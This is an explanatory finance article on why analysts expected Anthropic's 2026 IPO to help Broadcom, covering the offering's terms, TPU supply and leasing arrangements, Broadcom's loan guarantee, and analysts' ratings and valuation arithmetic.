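# Why analysts expected Anthropic's IPO to benefit Broadcom

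## Broadcom, Anthropic and the share sale

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the weeks before the sale, stock analysts argued that it would also benefit Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic and whose shares were then about a third below their June high. MarketWatch's *How Broadcom's stock can surge* (2026) reports the view of Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, that successful share sales by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI should allow Broadcom to meet its financial targets.

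### The two companies

Broadcom sells semiconductors and business software. Its best-known software, VMware, lets a company divide its servers into many virtual machines and is sold by subscription. Its chips include networking chips, which move data between machines in a data centre, and AI chips, which it develops with a few very large customers. Outside manufacturers, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, make the AI chips. Broadcom earns revenue from them as it delivers them, so its AI revenue rises and falls with those few customers' orders. In September, chief executive Hock Tan forecast $115 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026, MarketWatch reported.

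Anthropic sells access to Claude. Individuals pay by subscription, and businesses pay largely by usage. On its IPO website, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth had slowed in that quarter, though he thought it was probably picking up again in the fourth.

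Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion, while its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion. Most of the gap comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrower. Amazon holds notes with $6.2 billion of principal that convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, valued that claim at $152.8 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic has to book each increase in the value of the notes as a charge against its results, so a rising share price lowers its reported results without using any cash.

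Anthropic spends most of its cash on computing capacity, which the industry calls compute. It mostly rents this capacity from cloud companies or leases the equipment. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and noted that the company orders capacity well before it expects to use it. To do this, Anthropic needs either a lot of cash on hand or suppliers and lenders who trust it to pay later. Broadcom is one of those suppliers and has also offered to be a lender.

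Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic include a small amount of software work, though the analysts' case for Broadcom's shares concerns chips. Dante Orsini, an executive at the VMware partner 11:11 Systems, said in *VMware Partner* (Haranas, 2026) that Broadcom had worked with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to harden one of the main VMware products against attack.

### Custom chips, TPUs and gigawatts

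When Claude answers a question, computers do an immense number of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time. An AI accelerator is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work simultaneously. The most familiar accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia sells the same GPU to everyone, and buyers can run many kinds of program on it.

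A custom AI accelerator is a chip designed for one customer's AI work. Broadcom calls these chips XPUs, while analysts often call them ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). The designers can leave out circuits the customer does not need and fit the memory and the links between chips to the models the customer runs, which saves electricity and money on every calculation. But the customer must pay a large design bill before the first chip exists, and the finished chip has fewer potential buyers than a GPU. Custom chips therefore make sense only for companies that want very large numbers of them. As a result, a business like Broadcom's will have few AI customers, and the finances of any one of them can matter a good deal to Broadcom's shareholders.

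The custom accelerator in this case is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU. A TPU's core is a grid of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes data directly to its neighbour. Avoiding a trip to memory at every step saves energy, because moving a number across a chip can take more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Google built the first TPUs for its own services and later began to rent them out through its cloud business. Broadcom has developed them with Google for more than a decade, according to MarketWatch.

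Broadcom customizes the TPU for Google, not Anthropic, though Anthropic is a heavy user of the chip. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Electrical power is a practical measure of computing capacity because chips differ so much from one generation to the next that a count of them means little. Electricity is also often the scarcest thing on a data-centre site, since the grid connection and cooling plant take years to build and limit how many machines of any kind the owner can run there. If one accelerator drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling, one gigawatt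 would run about 670,000 of them.

A contract for a given number of gigawatts indicates how big the buildings and power lines must be, but it does not fix how much Broadcom will earn. Two one-gigawatt sites can differ in cost, and one with newer chips can perform several times as many calculations as the other.

### From draft filing to listing

A private company's shares belong to its founders, its employees and investors who negotiated their purchases individually. In an initial public offering (IPO), the company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange, where anyone can trade them. Banks acting as underwriters gather orders, agree a price with the company, and buy the shares at a small discount to resell.

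A company raises money in an offering only from the new shares it issues. If an early investor sells existing shares in the same offering, that investor keeps the proceeds. The company receives only the offer price for each new share, even if the price later rises. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, almost $6 above the offer price, but Zinner pointed out that those trades were between investors and did not change what Anthropic had raised.

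Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus disclosing its finances, its important contracts and the risks it sees. In the United States, the prospectus is the main part of a registration statement on Form S-1, which the company files with the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff review the filing for completeness, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the securities or vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. The company is legally liable for misleading statements, so a prospectus is better evidence than a press release, and far better than an analyst's guess. Much of what outsiders know about the contracts between Anthropic and Broadcom comes from Anthropic's prospectus.

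On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced a private fundraising of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Four days later Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for its share sale to the SEC, without giving a price or number of shares. A confidential draft lets a company deal with the regulator's comments before competitors and investors can read its accounts. On 1 October, while the draft was still confidential, Reuters reported on its contents, including Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender, in the story that KSL carried.

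Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, leaving the price and number of shares blank. Luria's argument about Broadcom appeared in the press the next day. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the final price that evening. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the sale closed a day later.

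### What Anthropic sold, and for how much

Both the number of shares and the price were higher in the final terms than in the amendment. In its pricing notice, Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The 825 million shares in the amendment would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the earlier price range, so the offering grew by a third within a day or so. The Associated Press described it as the biggest IPO ever.

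Most news reports used a figure of $81 billion, which leaves out two further sales. The underwriters used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the offer price. Anthropic also sold shares directly to seven companies in a private placement, outside the public offering. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the combined total at about $119.5 billion before fees.

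| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the public offering | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the public offering | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | Earlier shareholders |
| Underwriters' extra shares | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.5 billion | Anthropic: $117.6 billion before fees |

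These numbers agree with the final prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 19 November. Citing the prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors puts the shares outstanding after the offering and the placement at 13,219,642,276, or 13,366,642,276 if the underwriters used their whole option, a difference of exactly 147 million. The same source gives the underwriters' discount as about 56 cents a share, with none on the placement. The discount totals about $620 million and leaves Anthropic with just under $117 billion, in line with the company's own estimate, which Zinner quotes. The $117 billion is the relevant figure for what Anthropic can afford to pay its suppliers, and it is more than 40 percent above the headline figure.

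Google and AMD, another chip company, had promised Anthropic financing before the IPO, and $12.5 billion of what they paid in the placement counted against those promises, so that part was not new support. Anthropic got the $12.5 billion sooner and without the earlier conditions, but it can now draw that much less from the two companies later, as Zinner explained.

Headlines valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as in the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors reached that number only by counting every share that Anthropic might one day issue, including those due to employees and, under its notes, to Amazon. Based on the shares outstanding, the value was about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic cannot spend either sum, but with a high valuation it could raise a given amount in future by giving up a smaller part of the company.

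Broadcom was one of seven buyers in the placement. It invested $1.0 billion, the same as Microsoft and the memory maker Micron, and a tenth of what Google and Nvidia each invested. It received 12,048,192 Class N shares, or about 0.09 percent of Anthropic. Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Even if Anthropic's share price doubled, Broadcom would gain only about $1 billion, less than one percent of the AI revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. The stake is too small to explain why analysts expected the IPO to benefit Broadcom.

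When the sale closed, Broadcom paid money to Anthropic, its customer, and received none of the proceeds. Anthropic has said that it will use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. That could include payments to Broadcom, but it does not commit Anthropic to any.

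## The argument that Broadcom would gain, and who made it

Two announcements on Monday 26 October 2026 prompted the argument that Broadcom would gain from Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic published its prospectus, and that afternoon Broadcom announced that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley would finance $63 billion of chips and networking equipment for Anthropic to lease, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of what the lenders are owed. By the next day, analysts had sent their clients notes on both announcements. Of the three analysts MarketWatch quoted, two wrote about the financing, and only Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson argued that the IPO itself would help Broadcom's shares.

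### Luria's upgrade

Luria raised his rating on Broadcom from neutral to buy and his price target, the level he expects the shares to reach, from $350 to $400. Broadcom had closed at $329.17 on the Monday, so the new target implied a gain of 21.5 percent.

An index of semiconductor companies had risen 60 percent since the start of the year, while Broadcom's shares had fallen 2 percent. Luria attributed part of this gap to worry about the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs. The two companies were on course to become Broadcom's largest customers for custom chips, and over the previous weeks investors had come to doubt their finances. Broadcom's shares traded at 16 times its expected 2027 earnings. MarketWatch quoted Luria as arguing that, at that price, investors seemed to rate the chances of both IPOs as "near zero". He saw "significant upside" for Broadcom if both succeeded.

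Anthropic's listing met only half of that condition, which covers two companies. Luria expected OpenAI to follow and raise even more money, but two days after Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that OpenAI's IPO was now expected in 2027.

Luria had been one of the more doubtful analysts, and after his upgrade his price target was still much lower than most. *Not One Analyst Rates Broadcom a Sell. What Are They Missing?* (Thoelcke, 2026) put the average target at $533.42 on 13 November and found no sell rating among 51 analysts.

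The upgrade itself is better supported than the inference that Broadcom's low share price reflects doubts about the IPOs. Luria observed that Nvidia and Micron were also trading "as if the cycle is already over", and he thought scepticism about the two AI companies had hurt other chip shares too. That is possible, but all three chip makers could also trade at a discount if investors simply feared that AI spending had peaked, and an Anthropic IPO would do less to ease that fear.

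### Other analysts, for and against

Sebastien Naji of William Blair reported that Broadcom had already counted the deliveries covered by the $63 billion financing in its expected shipments for the following year, so the deal made existing forecasts safer but did not add to them. He also noted that the equipment would meet only about half of Anthropic's needs in 2027, and he expected more such deals. William Stein of Truist saw "some, but minimal risk" in Broadcom's guarantee in the deal, which could cost the company up to $43 billion. Broadcom would lose money only if Anthropic missed its lease payments and the owners of the chips could not find another user. Stein thought this "remarkably unlikely" because so many AI developers use TPUs.

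Mike Harrison of the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn disagreed. On Friday 13 November, six days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he cut Broadcom from buy to neutral and lowered his target from $595 to $398. His main worry was the same guarantee. Redburn thought it could become a serious financial risk if Anthropic and other leading AI developers failed to become self-sufficient, according to International Business Times' *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop* (2026). AktienCheck's *Broadcom-Aktie* (2026) gives a related reason: Broadcom's growth depends on a handful of AI developers and cloud companies, so it would be affected at once if one of them cut its budget or moved its orders elsewhere.

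| Analyst | Firm | Reported | Rating on Broadcom | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil Luria | D.A. Davidson | 27 October | Neutral to buy | $350 to $400 |
| Sebastien Naji | William Blair | 27 October | Not given by MarketWatch | Not given by MarketWatch |
| William Stein | Truist | 27 October | Not given by MarketWatch | Not given by MarketWatch |
| Mike Harrison | Rothschild & Co Redburn | 13 November | Buy to neutral | $595 to $398 |
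| Average of analysts | | 13 November | No sell ratings among 51 | $533.42 |

Luria and Harrison disagreed about how much weight to give the guarantee, but their price targets ended up $2 apart, at about $400, after one raised his and the other cut his. Much of the difference between their ratings reflects the share price when each was issued. Broadcom closed at about $364 the day before Harrison's note, so the shares had to rise 9 percent to reach his target. From the price at which Luria upgraded them, they would have had to rise 21 percent to reach the same target.

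Harrison was also wary of the reason for the rise. Investors had moved into Broadcom that week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and Redburn called the move "a trade on sentiment rather than a confirmed structural change". Redburn said Broadcom could still benefit once the firm's concerns about it were resolved, but expected that to take time.

Investors and commentators outside the brokerages were also split. On CNBC on 27 October, the investor Stephanie Link said the Anthropic deal had secured about $60 billion of Broadcom's 2027 revenue. On the same programme, the money manager Jenny Harrington saw it as a problem that Broadcom's chief executive had to get involved in funding another company. The presenter Jim Cramer asked what would happen when weaker companies than Broadcom and Anthropic tried the same kind of deal. Thoelcke, who collected these remarks, described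 the objections as a case that no analyst was making. However, in a note published the same day, Harrison made a good part of that case, though he went no further than a neutral rating.

### From the IPO to the share price

None of these people set out the whole case. Their separate statements combine into an argument with six steps, and Broadcom's shareholders gain in the way Luria described only if all six hold.

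| Link | Who stated it | Who doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| The IPO brings Anthropic cash | Luria, Lango | None of those quoted |
| Anthropic becomes a safer payer | Lango; implied by Luria | Harrison, if AI developers stay dependent on outside money |
| Anthropic pays for its leased chips and leases more | Stein on payment, Naji on further deals; implied by Luria | Harrison |
| Lenders never call on Broadcom's guarantee | Stein, Broadcom | Harrison |
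| Broadcom's forecasts become believable | Luria; Link for 2027 | Sirois, until Broadcom delivers |
| Investors pay more for each dollar of profit | Luria | Harrison, who distrusted the November rally |

Lango (2026), a newsletter writer, gave the clearest statement that cash makes Anthropic a safer payer. *Anthropic IPO*, written on the first morning of trading, says a stronger balance sheet gives suppliers and partners more confidence that "this customer can pay its bills". Anthropic orders capacity long before earning anything from it, so a large cash balance lets it keep paying through a few bad quarters and makes a lender more willing to finance the next order.

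Anthropic may be no safer after raising more money if it then commits to proportionately more spending. Lango suggested watching when the payments fall due, how much cash the business generates in the meantime, and what other financing it can find. A successful offering would show that investors would fund Anthropic on these terms, but he wanted to see other companies' deals succeed before concluding that money had become easier to raise across the industry. That caution matters for Luria's argument, which needs OpenAI to succeed too.

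The reasons analysts gave for trusting the leases and the guarantee would be equally good or bad if Anthropic had stayed private. Stein relied on other users' demand for TPUs. In a filing of 27 October, Broadcom called a loss on the guarantee improbable, partly because it expected its customer to show a "strong profitability trajectory". The IPO adds a cushion of cash, but this contributes less than the full argument suggests.

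The additional financing deals Naji forecasts would mean more leases and more sales for Broadcom. But if lenders insist on the same support for the next $63 billion as they did this time, Broadcom's possible losses will grow along with its revenue, and both will depend on the same customer. For investors, the value of Anthropic extending its leases therefore depends partly on who guarantees the extension.

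Luria expected successful IPOs to let Broadcom meet its AI revenue targets, which double to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Those targets require more than money. Broadcom's managers have pointed to shortages of land, electrical power, high-bandwidth memory and substrates (the boards on which chips sit), although Tan said in September that the company had secured enough supply for the 2027 target. The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts for spending on AI accelerators in November, citing tighter financing, weaker demand and regulatory scrutiny, according to International Business Times' *Broadcom Drops for Second Day* (2026). Anthropic's IPO eases the financing but does not directly address demand or regulatory scrutiny.

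Investors may also wait to see the revenue before they bid up Broadcom's shares. In *Broadcom's $63B Anthropic Deal Could Be The One*, Sirois (2026) judged that the financing had given Broadcom a funded customer for its most ambitious forecast yet, but that Wall Street was still holding back until the company delivered. Thoelcke's findings support this. Broadcom had beaten analysts' earnings estimates for nine quarters in a row, yet its shares fell more than 11 percent after two of those reports.

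### What a higher multiple is worth

The final link concerns the price-earnings multiple, which is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. Investors accept a higher multiple when they expect the profit to grow and last.

In mid-November 48 analysts expected Broadcom to earn an average of $19.47 a share in fiscal 2027. At the closing price of 26 October, the day before MarketWatch reported Luria's upgrade, the multiple was:

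$329.17 ÷ $19.47 = 16.9

Luria's figure of 16 implies a slightly higher estimate, of about $20.60 a share. He may have used the calendar year, which runs two months later than Broadcom's fiscal year and so takes in more of the growth. On the average estimate, his target of $400 works out as:

$400 ÷ $19.47 = 20.5

Broadcom's shares could reach $400 without any increase in the profit analysts expect, if investors paid $20.50 for each dollar of that profit instead of $16.90. Another company's IPO could raise the share price this way, without changing Broadcom's orders, by making the same profit look more certain. To justify the average target of $533.42 on the same earnings, investors would have to pay $27.40 per dollar, and an analyst with that target probably also expects more profit in later years.

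If Anthropic delayed some orders and Broadcom earned a fifth less than expected, it would earn about $15.60 a share. Even at Luria's higher multiple, the shares would then be worth about $320, which is less than they cost before his upgrade. If the multiple stayed at 16.9, they would be worth about $263. The multiple and the profit estimate tend to move together, because news that cuts the estimate also makes investors less sure of the remaining profit. Broadcom earned $3.32 a share in its fiscal third quarter on the measure analysts use, or $13.28 at a yearly rate, so the estimate of $19.47 already assumes growth of almost half.

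Harrison applied the same idea to a later year. He calculated that the shares were trading at only 11 times the fiscal 2028 earnings implied by Broadcom's own guidance. At that week's price of about $350, that means a profit of roughly $32 or $33 a share. If investors had believed in that profit and paid 18 times earnings for it, as they were then doing for 2027, the shares would have cost close to $600. Either Broadcom was very cheap or most investors did not believe the 2028 guidance, and Harrison's downgrade suggests that he was not ready to bet on the first explanation.

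### Owning Anthropic and selling to it

Investors expected other companies to benefit too. Lango wrote that the result of the IPO would affect the financing behind purchases from Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and AMD. Luria expected Nvidia and Micron to rise along with Broadcom as demand for AI hardware continued. Amazon also stands to gain because of its convertible notes. These companies stand to gain in two different ways, so any ranking of winners depends on which kind of gain is counted.

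Based on holdings alone, Amazon would gain far more than Broadcom from a rise in Anthropic's share price. Amazon's notes convert into about 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, so each $10 increase in the share price would add about $18 billion to their value. The same increase would add about $1.2 billion to each of the stakes that Nvidia and Google bought in the private placement. Their full gains would be larger because both had invested in Anthropic before. Broadcom would gain about $120 million.

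Suppliers gain when Anthropic has the money to order and pay. A rise in its share price after the listing doesn't directly benefit them. Amazon, Google and Nvidia are suppliers as well as owners, since Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic and Nvidia makes chips that cloud companies rent out. But a late payment from Anthropic would hurt them less than it would hurt Broadcom, because Amazon and Alphabet each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely from shoppers and advertisers, and Nvidia sells to nearly every large AI developer.

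Broadcom is much more exposed. AktienCheck reported that AI chips brought in 56 percent of its revenue in its fiscal third quarter, up from 49 percent the quarter before. Its AI outlook depends on six customers for custom chips, and Haranas wrote in early October that Anthropic was likely to become its largest chip customer the following year. If Link was right that the financing secured about $60 billion of revenue for 2027, Anthropic accounts for around half of Broadcom's AI forecast for that year. A stronger Anthropic therefore protects Broadcom's sales and, because Broadcom also backs Anthropic's leases, makes a large loss less likely.

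This explains why some expected Broadcom to benefit most. The German headline *Broadcom wird größter Profiteur des Anthropic-IPOs* (2026), published on 28 October, calls it the biggest beneficiary of the IPO. Luria singled out Broadcom as the company whose targets depended on the two IPOs, but he did not call it the biggest beneficiary in the remarks that MarketWatch reported. Broadcom's shares had also done so much worse than those of other chip companies that good news about Anthropic seemed able to raise them more.

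Other analysts had no reason to use the same ranking. Lango focused on whether AI companies could still raise money, and he saw Broadcom as one of several suppliers that could gain or lose depending on the answer. Some analysts liked Broadcom's link to Anthropic for reasons that did not depend on an IPO. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks* reported that the financial firm Macquarie saw a $40 billion opportunity in Anthropic's growing need for compute. Naji upgraded AMD in mid-November, citing its ordinary server processors. Harrison thought Broadcom's dependence on Anthropic made it the company most likely to gain if Anthropic was strong and to lose if it was weak.

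### Whether the analysts' employers had a stake

A bank that earns fees from selling shares has a reason to want good news about the company issuing them, and its analysts may feel some pressure to write favourably about that company. That pressure could also affect research on Broadcom, since optimism about Broadcom's sales to Anthropic requires optimism about Anthropic. US rules separate analysts from their firms' bankers and require research notes to disclose conflicts. But those disclosures centre on the company the note covers, so a reader of a note on Broadcom could easily miss the bank's fee from Anthropic.

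Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the IPO. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported their selection in June and added that JPMorgan was also involved. When the prospectus became public, Anthropic (2026) directed investors to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for copies. Morgan Stanley sold Anthropic's shares and also helped arrange the financing for Anthropic's chips. Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Blackstone arranged that financing with it.

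The four analysts in the table worked for D.A. Davidson, William Blair, Truist and Rothschild & Co Redburn. None of these firms led the IPO or was among the arrangers that Broadcom announced for the chip financing. A smaller role in the IPO is harder to rule out, because Parekh counted twenty banks in the underwriting group besides Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and mid-sized American firms such as Truist and William Blair often take a small part in large offerings. Such a role would earn a firm much less than leading the sale, but it would still be a reason to read its analyst with some care.

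Conflicts of interest are a greater concern for the average target of $533.42 than for Luria's $400. Large investment banks normally publish research on a company of Broadcom's size, so the 51 analysts behind the ratings probably include some whose employers sold Anthropic's shares or arranged its chip leases. Their targets could still be right. Most of the analysts were probably optimistic about Broadcom long before the IPO, and Redburn's target had stood at $595 until Harrison cut it. But with these possible conflicts, the lack of sell ratings is weak evidence that the guarantee is harmless.

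Commentators outside the banks have interests of their own. Lango writes for a publisher that sells investment newsletters, and fund managers may own the shares they discuss on television. Still, these interests did not lead everyone to praise Broadcom, since Lango was cautious about the wider market and Harrington objected to the financing.

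## What Broadcom supplies to Anthropic

The analysts' argument depends on Anthropic continuing to take Broadcom's equipment, but Anthropic often doesn't pay for it on delivery. Google pays for some of the chips that run Claude, and a company that exists only to buy and lease the equipment pays for others. How much the IPO money helps Broadcom therefore depends on who pays whom at each step from a TPU's design to its use.

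### From Google's design to a working machine

Google designs the TPU's architecture, which includes the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory beside them and the instructions the chip can carry out. It also writes the software that translates an AI model into those instructions. Broadcom then turns this architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The layout fixes the position of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Even if the architecture is good, a poor layout can make signals arrive late or parts of the chip overheat.

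Broadcom also adds its own circuits, including the high-speed links between chips. Inside a chip, data travels along many parallel wires, and there is no room to run them all to the next chip. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) sends the data as a very fast stream over a few wires, and a matching circuit at the other end spreads it out again. Thousands of TPUs may work on one model at once and constantly exchange results, so slow links would leave expensive arithmetic units idle. Tom's Hardware also credits Broadcom with the chip's power management and its packaging, the mounting of the silicon and its memory on a shared base.

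TSMC manufactures the silicon, and memory makers supply the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Broadcom appears to buy both. Tan told analysts on a June 2026 call that the company had secured enough silicon wafers and memory for 2026 and 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. A good deal of the price of a TPU therefore goes to Broadcom's own suppliers.

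Broadcom also sells the switch chips that connect TPUs in a data centre, as well as lasers and signal processors for optical cables. Networking made up almost 40 percent of its AI revenue in the quarter that ended in early May, though Tan expected about 30 percent in more ordinary times. Some of this equipment connects other companies' processors, so neither percentage measures networking's share of what Broadcom supplies to Anthropic.

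Broadcom's role depends on its contracts with Google. In a securities filing of 6 April 2026, Broadcom disclosed one agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and another to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, until as late as 2031. Tan told analysts in June that Google had committed a "very substantial" sum but would probably use other suppliers too. Broadcom may therefore earn little or nothing from some of the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google in future.

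### Who pays Broadcom, and when

Anthropic can use finished TPUs through Google Cloud, or it can get Google-designed TPUs that Broadcom supplies. Verdict reported that Broadcom would supply the TPU capacity due from 2027.

If Anthropic uses Google Cloud, Google buys the chips from Broadcom, installs them and rents computing time to Anthropic. Broadcom earns its money when Google takes delivery, so a late payment by Anthropic would hurt Google first. It would hurt Broadcom only if Google then ordered fewer chips.

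Chips that Broadcom supplies more directly go to data centres that Anthropic rents from other companies. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, traces the first large batch. A special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, raised about $35 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents five sites from their developers and provides the space to Anthropic. The sites have power for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the two largest, Meridian Arc and Lake Mariner, account for more than half of that. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations of the leased chips.

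The SPV draws its loans in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. If a developer finishes a building late or a power connection is delayed, deliveries may have to wait, which would also delay some of Broadcom's revenue. Once the equipment is in place, the SPV repays the lenders with Anthropic's lease payments. More cash at Anthropic does not get Broadcom paid sooner for a batch that lenders have already financed, though it may help with the next batch.

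*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts filed with the prospectus also require an Anthropic subsidiary to pay quarterly fees to Broadcom itself under an equipment lease. When Broadcom leases out its own equipment, it collects the price over several years but has to pay TSMC and its other suppliers near the start. It therefore has a good reason to bring in outside lenders who will buy the equipment on delivery.

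Google presumably also pays Broadcom for design work on the TPU. After delivery, Broadcom earns more from increased use of Claude only when Anthropic, or Google on Anthropic's behalf, needs more machines.

Only some of Anthropic's spending on computing reaches Broadcom. When it announced its April agreement with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) said it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs, and named Amazon as its main cloud provider. Anthropic can move some of its work between kinds of chips, so money from the IPO could go to Broadcom's competitors.

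### The orders from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, Broadcom disclosed a $10 billion order for custom AI chips from a customer it did not name. TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom's Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) recounts that many outsiders guessed the buyer was OpenAI. On an earnings call on 11 December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the buyer and said the order was for racks of Ironwood, Google's latest TPU at the time, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. Channel Dive reported that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion of equipment for delivery in late 2026.

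The two orders total $21 billion. Analysts at the bank Mizuho later estimated that Broadcom would record the same amount of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026, so they seem to have expected Broadcom to deliver both orders on time.

In March 2026 Tan said that Broadcom had made a very good start on supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt that year, and by June he put the figure at "over one gigawatts". Tom's Hardware instead attributes the gigawatt due in 2026 to an agreement that Anthropic and Google Cloud announced in October 2025. The two accounts probably describe at least some of the same chips, since Google and Broadcom both help supply them, so the figures can't safely be added to make 2 gigawatts.

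The largest commitment came in April 2026, when Broadcom said in a filing that Anthropic would get access through Broadcom to approximately 3.5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, beginning in 2027. This was in addition to the gigawatt for 2026. The filing described the 3.5 gigawatts as part of the "multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to. Anthropic's announcement the same day did not include the 3.5-gigawatt figure or mention any condition on the deal.

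Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". The filing's description of the deal gives no revenue or profit threshold for success and no date for measuring it. It also doesn't specify whether Anthropic could take fewer chips if its sales disappointed, whether Broadcom could refuse to supply them, or who would bear the cost of chips already in production. The condition may be a term of the contract, or it may only be a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that Anthropic will buy less if its business struggles.

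Anthropic has so far met the condition of commercial success on any ordinary reading. Its annualized revenue was a little over $30 billion when it signed the deal and reached $68 billion in the third quarter, based on quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion. It is unclear whether the IPO affects the condition, because a company can raise a lot of money from investors while its sales stall, and it isn't known whether Broadcom would count that as commercial success.

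By October, Anthropic's commitment looked firmer than the April wording suggests. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, cites Reuters' account of the prospectus, which reported that Anthropic had committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs. Some kinds of default could make much of what Anthropic owed under its leases due at once, so it could not simply abandon the lease. The reported sum has no accompanying gigawatt figure, so it is unclear how much of the April capacity the lease covers.

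In June, Tan told analysts that the April agreement would give Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts" from 2027, more than the 3.5 gigawatts in the filing. He did not mention the 3.5 figure or explain the difference. The companies may have enlarged the deal, or 5 gigawatts may have been Anthropic's whole commitment from the start, with 3.5 coming through Broadcom and 1.5 through Google Cloud. The second explanation would fit the filing's description of the 3.5 gigawatts as part of something bigger. The filing's number is safer for estimating Broadcom's sales because it refers specifically to capacity that Anthropic gets through Broadcom.

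Later news was mostly about delivering and paying for this capacity. In September Tan said Broadcom expected to speed up shipments of Ironwood to Anthropic that quarter, while the newer TPU 8i went to Google in high volume, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the first financing, for a 1-gigawatt deployment already under way, had closed in June.

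### Racks, chips and profit margins

Anthropic's 2025 orders were for whole racks. A rack contains accelerators, networking chips, optical parts, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment. If Broadcom sells the complete rack, it counts the full price as revenue, including the parts it bought from other companies. Converge Digest described this effect in December 2025.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Broadcom's chips for one rack cost $24 to make and sell for $60. The gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods, is $36, and the gross margin is 60 percent. If Broadcom instead sells the whole rack for $100, buying the other parts for $36 and charging $40 for them, its gross profit rises to $40 but its gross margin falls to 40 percent.

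| | Chips only | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 | $100 |
| Direct cost | $24 | $60 |
| Gross profit | $36 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 40% |

Revenue rises by two-thirds but gross profit by only a ninth, so the gross margin drops by 20 percentage points even though Broadcom makes slightly more money. According to VectorShift's summary of the December call, the sales to Anthropic would likewise lower the gross margin but add to operating profit in dollars. Broadcom also took responsibility for the full system, so it would presumably be blamed if a part it bought from another supplier failed.

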